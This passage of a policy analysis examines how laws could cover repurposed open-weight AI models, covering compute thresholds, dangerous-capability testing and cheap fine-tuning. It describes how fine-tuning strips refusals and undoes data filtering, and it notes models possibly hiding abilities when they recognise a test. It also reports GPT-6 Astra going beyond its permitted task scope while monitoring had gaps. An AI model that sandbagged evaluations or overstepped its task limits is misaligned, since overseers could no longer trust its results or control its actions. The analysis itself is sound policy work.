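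Another reply is that the threat of a lawsuit might make a company that modifies a model more careful. Under Ball's draft, a court hearing a claim about harm from AI should consider who had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in the setting where it caused harm. A company that fine-tuned Alder and ran the result itself would often have that control. But the court can act only after the harm, and a company with a dozen employees could not pay for the damage from an epidemic.

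A law on large developers could require Alder's maker to find out what a modest amount of fine-tuning would do to the model before releasing its weights. This is probably the best that an entity rule can offer for open models, although it depends on one company guessing what thousands of others will try. Officials also could not adjust the July FRONTIER Act if small firms turned out to matter more than legislators expected, because it would let them raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them.

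### A laboratory with money and no sales

Revenue tests also miss investor-funded laboratories that sell nothing. Such a laboratory might spend $1.2 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The designs treat it very differently.

| Design | Financial test | Result for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustration | More than $1 billion in research spending in a year | Full duties |
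| Ball's draft bill | At least $1 billion in research spending over 36 months | Must publish a safety framework |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than $500 million in revenue in a year, for the extra duties | Basic duties only |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending over 36 months, for large developers | No framework or yearly audit |
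| White House accord | None | Nothing unless it signs |

The case for revenue tests is reasonable for misuse but much weaker for theft, sabotage and loss of control. A laboratory with no sales probably has few users, so criminals have less chance to misuse its models. Accountants also already check revenue, and a revenue test protects young companies. But theft, sabotage and loss of control can happen before a company has any customers. The model involved in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased.

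A spending test fits those dangers better, which is one reason to prefer Ball and Ramakrishnan's version to California's. Their version also applies sooner than the July FRONTIER Act because it includes what a company plans to spend this year, whereas the Act counts only spending from the previous 36 months. A new laboratory spending $80 million a month would take just over a year to reach $1 billion in past spending, even if it had the money from the start.

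Companies could try to hide their spending by spreading it across several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already deal with this through banking regulation's tests for common control and courts' power to look behind a company set up to avoid liability. They add that a suspicious reorganisation would be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier. Ball's draft counts two companies as affiliates if one owns at least a quarter of the other's voting interests. The July FRONTIER Act counts the amount a company paid or incurred, whether the company records the cost immediately or spreads it over several years, so it can't use that accounting choice to lower its total.

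### The same change by different companies

Suppose Alder's developer spends $2 billion a year on frontier research and the four companies that adopt Alder are small. Alder took too little compute to count as a frontier model under SB 53, but a spending test would still cover its developer. The four companies would have no duties, so the easiest way to judge the design is to ask what would change if a large developer did the same work.

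A frontier law would do hardly anything in case 1. Even if Alder's developer built the hiring tool, unfairly rejecting older applicants is not the kind of severe harm that such a law aims to prevent. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on particular uses may still be necessary.

The virology model in case 2 would matter much more. If Alder's developer had trained it, the developer would have to consider what the model could do alongside its other systems, and disclose the work if it was likely to add substantially to the risk of severe harm. When the small company does the same training, it reports to nobody. Alder's developer could only have anticipated the danger before releasing the weights.

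In case 3, an entity trigger works best when a large laboratory carries out the distillation. The laboratory's existing duties would cover the smaller model however little compute it took, and a regulator would not have to prove that the model was distilled from Alder. But the small company in the original example could make an identical model without taking on any of those duties.

In case 4, the large developer would have to report its decision to add the browser, code execution and extra inference compute if they were likely to make its agent much better at hacking, even though the weights had not changed. The company with ten employees could sell the same agent without telling anyone.

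## Whether training compute is a good enough stand-in for capability

Most of the laws described so far rely on training compute somewhere, because it is the best indicator legislators have of a model's abilities before the model exists.

Heim and Koessler explain why training compute is a useful clue to capability. Under regular relationships called scaling laws, a model's prediction errors shrink as training compute increases, and models that predict better tend to be more capable. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies without a separate test of their size. Developers have less reason to evade the threshold by cutting compute, because that usually gives them a weaker model.

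Developers can also usually estimate a model's training compute before the main training run. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, estimates that a developer typically knows whether its model will pass one to three weeks before that run begins.

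### Counting Alder's operations

For many language models, developers can estimate training compute by multiplying three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six comes from the work each parameter requires per token: about two operations to make a prediction and four more to calculate how the weights should change. Suppose Alder has 500 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens:

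6 × (5×10^11) × (10^13) = 3×10^25 FLOP

The formula suits models that use all their parameters on every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, developers count just the active ones.

A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips reached. By this method, 10,000 A100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would need about 40 weeks to train Alder. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both calculations, because a large gap between them could expose a false report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and Britain have no independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

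The Commission accepts estimates within a 30 per cent margin of error. Even with that margin, Alder is clearly above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26. Its developer therefore has systemic-risk duties in Europe but none under California's frontier law. Neither threshold is a known point at which models become dangerous, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge great uncertainty about how much risk comes with a given amount of compute.

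The total also depends on what a developer has to count. For the EU's systemic-risk threshold, the Commission includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer throws away. If someone merges two models, the Commission adds their training compute. Averaging two models of 6×10^24 FLOP each would therefore produce a model counted at 1.2×10^25, which is over the threshold, with almost no new computation. The Commission leaves out safety tests, failed experiments, the training of a teacher model used for distillation, and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during its training.

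### Compute as a first filter

Because compute is such a rough proxy, Heim and Koessler defend it only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and examine the model, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. A law could require some precautions from the start, such as protecting the weights, as long as it lets the developer drop any that prove unnecessary. Capability tests and risk estimates would be more accurate, but they come too late and cost too much to be used for deciding which models to examine.

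The EU's rules come fairly close to this. A provider above the threshold can argue in its notification that its model cannot match the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, together with what the model does, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained only to play chess or forecast the weather does not count as general-purpose, even if its training used 10^24 FLOP.

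When training compute is used as a first filter, missing a small but dangerous model is worse than catching a large but harmless one. The harmless model's developer has to run unnecessary tests, but perhaps nobody tests the dangerous model. Evidence that people can get dangerous abilities without much training compute is therefore a much stronger objection to Heim and Koessler's position than evidence that many large models are harmless, which is a fairly weak one.

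### More ability from less training

When the EU drafted its AI Act, 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute went into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. That figure comes from a 2025 article by writers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They argue that compute has since become a steadily worse proxy for capability, because developers now gain so much from later stages.

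Their main example compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which they believe OpenAI made by giving GPT-4o extra training in step-by-step reasoning. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48 to 77 per cent, and the score on the hardest level of a mathematics test rose from 50 to 95 per cent. They estimate that the extra training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that the same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 reason for longer before answering, rather than from the extra training.

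The Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar result with R1-Zero. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent after reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. An outside company could give Alder that much extra training and stay below the EU's one-third threshold for those who modify models.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning added little compute, only about 14 per cent even in the largest case they knew of. That advice is now out of date. Epoch AI estimated that the compute spent on reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total, so the EU was right to include it. But a simple total counts every operation equally, and an operation spent on reasoning training seems to add much more capability than one spent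 on further pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite 2023 estimates that improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. Improvements of that size would make Alder perform like a model trained with 1.5×10^26 to 6×10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold, while its official total might barely change.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Erben and colleagues say that regulators need to know how fast this happens, but that experiments to measure it are prohibitively expensive. Even if the requirement only halved every year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.25×10^24 in 2026, an eighth of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption.

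### Letting the model think for longer

Developers and users can also use compute after training, when they run the model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that the EU's threshold and the revoked American order both left out this inference compute. Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if the developer samples many answers or has the model reason for longer.

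The best data suggest that extra inference can make up for less training compute, but only to a limited extent. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models' test scores with their training compute and the number of tokens they generated. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,000, or roughly 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla reports the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, which does not match those token counts. Both figures fit an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using a tenth of the training compute would require 10 to 100 times as much inference.

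Matching a model with a hundred times the training compute would be much harder. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period studied, and that models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens. The benefit of extra thinking also varied by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. The larger gained about five times as much from each additional token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller gained more on a test of using tools to help customers. Larger models generally had the advantage on harder tests, which is somewhat reassuring if the most dangerous tasks are also hard.

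Ruiloba Portilla concludes that compute thresholds are still viable. The analysis came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement based on such thresholds. The analysis did not test help with weapons, and it found that the number of tokens models can use before their scores level off has grown over time. For the agent in case 4, a hundredfold increase in inference would be worth a tenfold increase in training compute, even on the least favourable of Villalobos and Atkinson's figures. Alder would then perform like a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, unless its scores levelled off first. The browser and the ability to run code could improve its performance further, and neither would be counted as training compute.

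Inference can also feed back into training. A developer can have a model think at length about many problems, keep the best answers and train the next model on them. This is becoming more affordable. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year. The EU's count of training compute should include the compute used to generate these answers if the developer keeps them private, but the Commission does not require anyone who trains on publicly released data to count the compute that produced it.

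### How many models are above the thresholds

More than 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by May 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), which reports Epoch AI's figures second-hand. A month earlier, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass it in the coming months. The two figures are roughly consistent, but both are imprecise. Fewer models will have passed 10^26, but a reliable count is hard to give because leading developers seldom publish their training compute.

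Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By that standard, the EU's threshold already covers too many, including older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommend raising it from 10^25 to 10^26. But Heim and Koessler report that the compute used for large training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in about 20 months, so raising the threshold once would restore the original number of covered models for less than two years.

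### Proposals to repair the threshold

Erben and colleagues therefore also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. If the largest run used 5×10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5×10^25 and Alder would no longer be covered. Tying the threshold to the frontier would keep the regulator's workload manageable. It makes less sense if the aim is to catch dangerous abilities, because Alder would be no less able to help someone make a weapon after another company trained a larger model. Society may become better at defending itself, partly by using newer models, but a regulator would have to check that it had.

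Other researchers want to count more of the compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would include all the compute a developer uses on a project, such as for training teacher models and abandoned versions. They would exempt work done purely for safety, so that developers have no reason to cut back on it. They would also add a separate threshold for cost and require an itemised report that auditors can check. These rules would make it harder for a large developer to hide most of a project in stages that don't count.

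They would do much less about repurposing, because Casper and colleagues exempt models that a developer downloads for free. The exemption is practical, since the developer often cannot find out how much compute went into an open model. But it means that a company that fine-tunes or distills Alder would not have to count any of the compute used to train Alder originally. The one suggested exception is for a developer that releases part of its own work openly and then builds on it within about six months.

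*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. If training had twice the weight of inference, a hundredfold increase in inference compute would count the same as a tenfold increase in training compute. Of these accounting changes, only this one would register the agent in case 4. However, Alder's developer cannot know before release how much inference compute other people will use to run Alder, and the right weights vary from task to task.

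Some proposals for international agreements use much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify the amount of compute above which they would ban training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. MIRI's proposal, the strictest, would also require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban additional training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so it accepts far more interference with ordinary research than the EU or California would. The virology company in case 2, which used 3×10^21 FLOP, would still be below all of these limits.

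Adding capability tests is the most promising fix, and Heim and Koessler, Epoch AI's article, and Erben and colleagues all allow for it. A regulator could examine models below the compute threshold if they scored unusually well for their reported compute. Erben and colleagues suggest this as a way to catch false reports, but it would also catch very capable small models whose compute was reported accurately. It would work only for models that somebody had tested and for abilities that the tests measured.

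### Why the EU's figure has not changed

The AI Act includes a process for updating its threshold. Under Article 51(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must amend the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, without new legislation.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the legal news service Out-Law that the compute threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with measures of capability. His reasons were that large numbers of models had probably passed it and that DeepSeek had reached frontier abilities with less compute. The Commission could raise the threshold to cover fewer models or lower it to catch efficient ones like DeepSeek's, but it can't do both with a single figure.

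In July 2025, as the Commission prepared to brief member states on its plans, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission gave low priority on the same list to the criteria for systemic risk, delaying work that could have made the compute figure matter less. By April it had not committed to a change, and Ansari's September survey lists 10^25 as the threshold in force. The Commission does not appear to have published a formal proposal to replace it.

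### What the four changes look like in FLOP

The table applies the Commission's method of counting to the original Alder and the four companies that adopt it.

| Case | Compute the company adds | Total for the resulting model | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hiring tool | None | 3×10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2. Virology fine-tune | 3×10^21 | 3.0003×10^25 | Yes | No |
| 3. Distilled model | 10^24 | 10^24 | No | No |
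| 4. Agent with tools | None | 3×10^25 | Yes | No |

None of the four changes moves a model from one side of a threshold to the other. The EU's threshold covers Alder in cases 1, 2 and 4 only because Alder was already above it. In case 3 the smaller model is below the threshold, however much it learned from Alder.

A repurposed model can cross a compute threshold if the repurposing adds a very large amount of compute. Another 8×10^25 FLOP of training would take Alder past 10^26, and under the EU's rules, merging it with another large model would also raise its total. Few companies that download an open-weight model will do anything on that scale.

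For the rest, the threshold is useful mainly because it lets a regulator identify Alder's developer before training begins, in time to require tests of likely modifications before anyone else has the weights.

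## Whether dangerous capability can be measured in time

Identifying Alder's developer before training does not reveal what Alder will be able to do. A capability trigger works only if someone finds a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, and evaluators must look for that ability with tests that merely simulate the danger.

### How evaluators build a test

Evaluators start with a threat scenario describing who might misuse the model, what that person wants and what obstacles they face. A hacking scenario might involve a criminal with little skill who wants control of a company's network. A biology scenario might involve someone with basic laboratory training who has no expert to ask. The scenario determines which results are worrying, so a model that saves an expert a few hours may add very little danger if the scenario is about novices.

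The next step is to choose tasks that resemble the attack. Many hacking tests use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. The UK government's AI Security Institute points out that these exercises test single skills, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. It therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with 32 steps from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Biological attacks are harder to imitate because evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. Instead, they set questions about laboratory problems or ask experts to grade written plans. Neither method shows whether a person could do the work in a laboratory.

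Evaluators then try to draw out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. They give it suitable tools, plenty of time and several attempts, and preferably use a version that does not refuse requests. Without this effort, a low score is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have failed to bring it out.

Comparing a model's score with human performance helps readers interpret it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts cyber tasks into four levels, the lowest for technical non-experts and the highest for experts. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take humans 20 hours. In biology, evaluators can compare two groups of people on the same task, one with the model and one with only the internet.

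Someone still has to decide which scores call for action. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. That success rate would disappoint a business that wanted to rely on the model, but a criminal who can cheaply try again needs only one success. A safety threshold should therefore be set at a low success rate, which a few runs cannot rule out. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time, for example, has about a 1 in 18 chance of failing ten times in a row.

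### The same model with a different setup

Some of the clearest evidence that setup matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle-solving test that puts a model into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores under two setups. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent in an adapted setup that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with the adapted one.

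The better setup also cost less, at about $19,000 for GPT-6 Astra's best result compared with $26,000 for the other setup. This matters for safety testing because evaluators sometimes assume that only a well-funded attacker would get more out of a model than they did.

OpenAI had found the problem in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, puzzled the company because the model had solved long-open problems in mathematics. Retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled the score. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI investigated because the score was embarrassing. A developer would welcome a low score on a weapons test, so a similar mistake there could easily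 go unnoticed.

Hacking tests have the same weakness. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by what they did inside a test network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, against 80 for Claude Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen then undercut this ranking by pairing Sonnet 5 with inexpensive extra software. The company in case 4 similarly adds tools to Alder.

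A law could prescribe one test setup for everybody. Results would be comparable, but the test would soon lag behind what attackers can do. The law could instead require the strongest setup the evaluator can reasonably obtain, but then two honest evaluators might disagree about whether a model is over the threshold. The second rule is better for safety, provided that evaluators publish enough detail for others to spot a weak attempt. However, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) complain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation.

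Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, performing below their ability or acting more carefully than they would in ordinary use. Better tools and more time may not correct for this. This possibility casts more doubt on low scores than on high ones, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is its hardest cyber range so far. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately left one out of Zero Energy, so a model had to discover its own way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National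 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

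Several test conditions limit what the result means. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not perform like this while their safeguards held. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned. An alert security team at a real company might have stopped them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders for this reason. But RAND also saw one model save time and money by building on a different model's progress in a system, so testing each model alone can also understate the danger.

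### When the score jumps from nothing to everything

If a law had attached duties to any model that solved AISI's Zero Energy range, the regulator would have had no sign from GPT-5.6 Sol's results that the next model would solve it every time. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected it to last much longer.

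Some of the suddenness comes from how a range is scored. A model has to complete the whole attack, so small gains in reliability at each step compound. In a simplified attack with 32 steps and no retries, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds in about 3 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds in about 72 per cent.

Tests with more gradations showed a less abrupt change between the same two generations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-evaluation company Irregular, describes a suite of tasks on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 per cent of the easy challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent. On the hard challenges the score rose from 17 to 39 per cent, and neither model solved any in the top category. The categories are evidently rough, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. The improvement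 was large, but a regulator watching these scores would have known that Sol already had some of the ability. A capability trigger should rely on tests like these, or on counts of the steps completed, because a pass-or-fail test can give no warning.

Measurement can also come too late. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, almost three months before AISI published its result. The delay did little harm in this case because OpenAI had already rated the model Critical based on its own tests, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI said its results supported that rating. If legal duties had to wait for the government's own measurement, they would have begun after the public had the model.

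A regulator also has to allow for dangerous abilities that developers did not try to create. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A company that fine-tuned Alder to write better accounting software might therefore make Alder better at hacking without intending to or checking for it.

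### Acting on a result that is not clear

When a developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability, it can apply safeguards anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. The best-known biology case came earlier, in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the filters and security that go with its lower biological threshold. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had the dangerous ability, but said it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for its earlier models.

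In one of Anthropic's trials, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic could not tell from the trial how many participants could have carried out their plans. It applied safeguards to Opus 4 that it did not apply to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, because it thought it could rule out the dangerous capability in Sonnet 4.

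Waiting for confirmation that a model is dangerous makes less sense in biology than in hacking. AISI can watch a model take over a simulated network from start to finish, but no evaluator can safely run a biological attack to see whether it succeeds. Some doubt will therefore remain however many questions the model answers, and a law that required proof might not apply until someone had used the model to make a weapon.

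The precaution's filters can block legitimate biologists, and a developer with inconclusive tests may keep its safeguards for years without learning whether they were needed. The larger problem for repurposing is that Anthropic's response depended on keeping control of Opus 4. A "cannot rule out" rule is therefore far more restrictive for open-weight models, and a developer would need better tests to justify releasing one.

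### How much room to leave

Another reply is to leave a safety margin, so that duties begin somewhat below the dangerous level of ability. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work this way. The margin has to cover whatever progress could happen before the next test, and estimates of that progress have been too low.

AISI measures hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since surpassed the earlier projections. If a developer keeps training its models and tests them every six months, the task length would grow between tests by a factor of about 1.7 at the November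 rate and 2.4 at the February rate. A safety margin based on the November estimate would therefore have been too small by February.

For an open-weight model, the margin has to cover gains over the rest of the model's useful life, including those from tools and techniques that nobody has invented yet. Changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. A developer that had allowed for a doubling would have badly underestimated the gain, although puzzle scores may not be a good guide to how far dangerous abilities can improve.

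### Testing again, and letting others test

Repeated tests can catch improvements that a margin misses. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an article on the news site Yellow, reports that in AISI's tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be chance. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also solved a simulated industrial control system, which no model had done before. A rule that required a new test only when a product got a new name might have missed this improvement.

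Brundage and colleagues think an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models, the surrounding software and how people use them. They want continuous automated checks and a new review after any major change. This suits a developer that runs its model as a service. Someone could also keep testing Alder after its release, and hospitals and banks would at least know to strengthen their defences if the result was bad.

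Outside evaluators have less reason than developers to prefer low scores, and can notice things the developer did not set out to measure. Gooding reports that independent tests of GPT-6 Astra found that the model went beyond the permitted scope of its tasks and that the monitoring had gaps. But outside evaluators may have little time. According to Constantin, AISI tested a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, whereas the EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Four days were enough to show that the model could break in, but if it had failed, such a short test would have been much less convincing evidence that it couldn't.

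Outsiders also depend on what the developer shows them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Bommasani and colleagues add that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science, and advise policymakers to plan for replacing metrics as well as updating their thresholds. Zero Energy illustrates the need for this, because raising the pass mark doesn't help once models score 100 per cent.

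The last reply, testing fine-tuned copies before release, is the most relevant to repurposing. The developer should fine-tune copies on harmless-looking data, such as programming exercises, as well as on data an attacker would choose. These tests would cover several of Alder's likely descendants, though not all of them.

### What a result is worth after the model changes

A successful attack is lasting evidence of a capability. Once GPT-6.2 Astra has broken into Zero Energy, new tools cannot overturn that result, and an exact copy of the model would have the same ability. Further training might remove the ability, but anyone claiming that it had would need to show it. A regulator can therefore reasonably apply a positive result to a model's descendants.

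A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. It shows only that particular people failed to make one version of the model succeed with certain tools and a certain amount of computation. Later users of an open-weight model can change all of these conditions. Alder's developer could honestly certify only that Alder, and copies the developer had fine-tuned in listed ways, stayed below the threshold under listed conditions.

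Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state such conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A law could apply the same idea to capability tests by requiring a new test when a change goes outside the stated conditions. Suppose Alder's certificate covered up to 10^22 FLOP of biological fine-tuning and up to ten times the usual inference compute. The agent in case 4 uses a hundred times the usual compute, so its maker would have to test it again. Alder's certificate would not cover the distilled model in case 3, because it is a different model.

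Case 2 is harder because the virology company's data may be more specialised than anything Alder's developer used in its tests, even though the company's 3×10^21 FLOP was well within the limit. The certificate would have to describe the kinds of data those tests used as well as the amount of training, and the company would have to read it before it started training.

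## How much a cheap modification can change a model

The virology company fine-tunes Alder with 3×10^21 FLOP. Under the EU's one-third rule, the company would become a provider only if it used more than 10^25 FLOP. The rule makes sense if a little training changes a model only a little.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways a modifier can make a model more dangerous, by improving its capabilities or weakening its safeguards, and either can happen by accident. Since 2025 researchers have also studied a third effect, in which training on one narrow task changes how a model behaves on unrelated ones. The three effects take very different amounts of compute to produce.

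### Lost safeguards

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply. OpenAI's researchers tried to work out what an attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before its release in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that after some further training, the model refused almost none of their unsafe requests and did as well as before on difficult science questions. Filters that run alongside a model are even easier to avoid, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

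A sturdier safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. These models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and biologists use them for tasks like predicting the effects of mutations. The team trained models with up to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and others on all but the viral ones. The largest filtered model was clearly worse than the unfiltered one at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but about as good on other proteins.

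The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins. The largest model recovered its lost performance on viral sequences after 1.4×10^19 to 2.4×10^19 FLOP, which cost $47 to $79 in chip time. Its original training on about 315 billion tokens took about 5.7×10^21 FLOP, by the formula used for Alder. Undoing the safeguard therefore took 0.25 to 0.42 per cent of that compute. Recovering the ability to predict viral mutations took about 0.1 per cent.

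Maiwald and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by O'Brien and colleagues on a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. Restoring what filtering had removed took up to 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, which Maiwald and colleagues think would now cost less than $100. This fine-tuning still takes orders of magnitude more compute than undoing refusal training. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data, and collecting it may be the hard part. Most of the protein model's measured loss was on a single family, the retroviruses, so its results are weaker evidence about other viruses.

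### New abilities

Wallace and colleagues also tested how much ability a skilled attacker could add to gpt-oss-120b with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained one copy further on biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises. They compared both copies with o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields.

The biology copy improved substantially on several tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. On a test requiring long written answers about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified copy beat the human expert baseline. The copy still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and roughly matched o3 on a set of outside tests.

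The hacking copy barely improved on the original model. Its gain on professional-level exercises was small enough to be chance, and it solved none of the simulated networks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches too soon. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that neither copy had reached High.

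This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can add little, but it concerns one model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, used simple tools and did not put back the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out. The newest models are also much better at long tasks. Training on the same hacking exercises might improve an open-weight model more if it no longer stopped too soon.

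With $1 million, the imagined attacker would come within a factor of three of the EU's threshold. According to the model card, the original training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so the threshold of one third is 700,000 hours. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, $1 million buys 250,000 hours, or about 12 per cent of the original, and reaching the threshold would cost $2.8 million.

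The reasoning training behind o1 and R1-Zero was on a similar scale, still below the EU's threshold, and added a great deal of ability.

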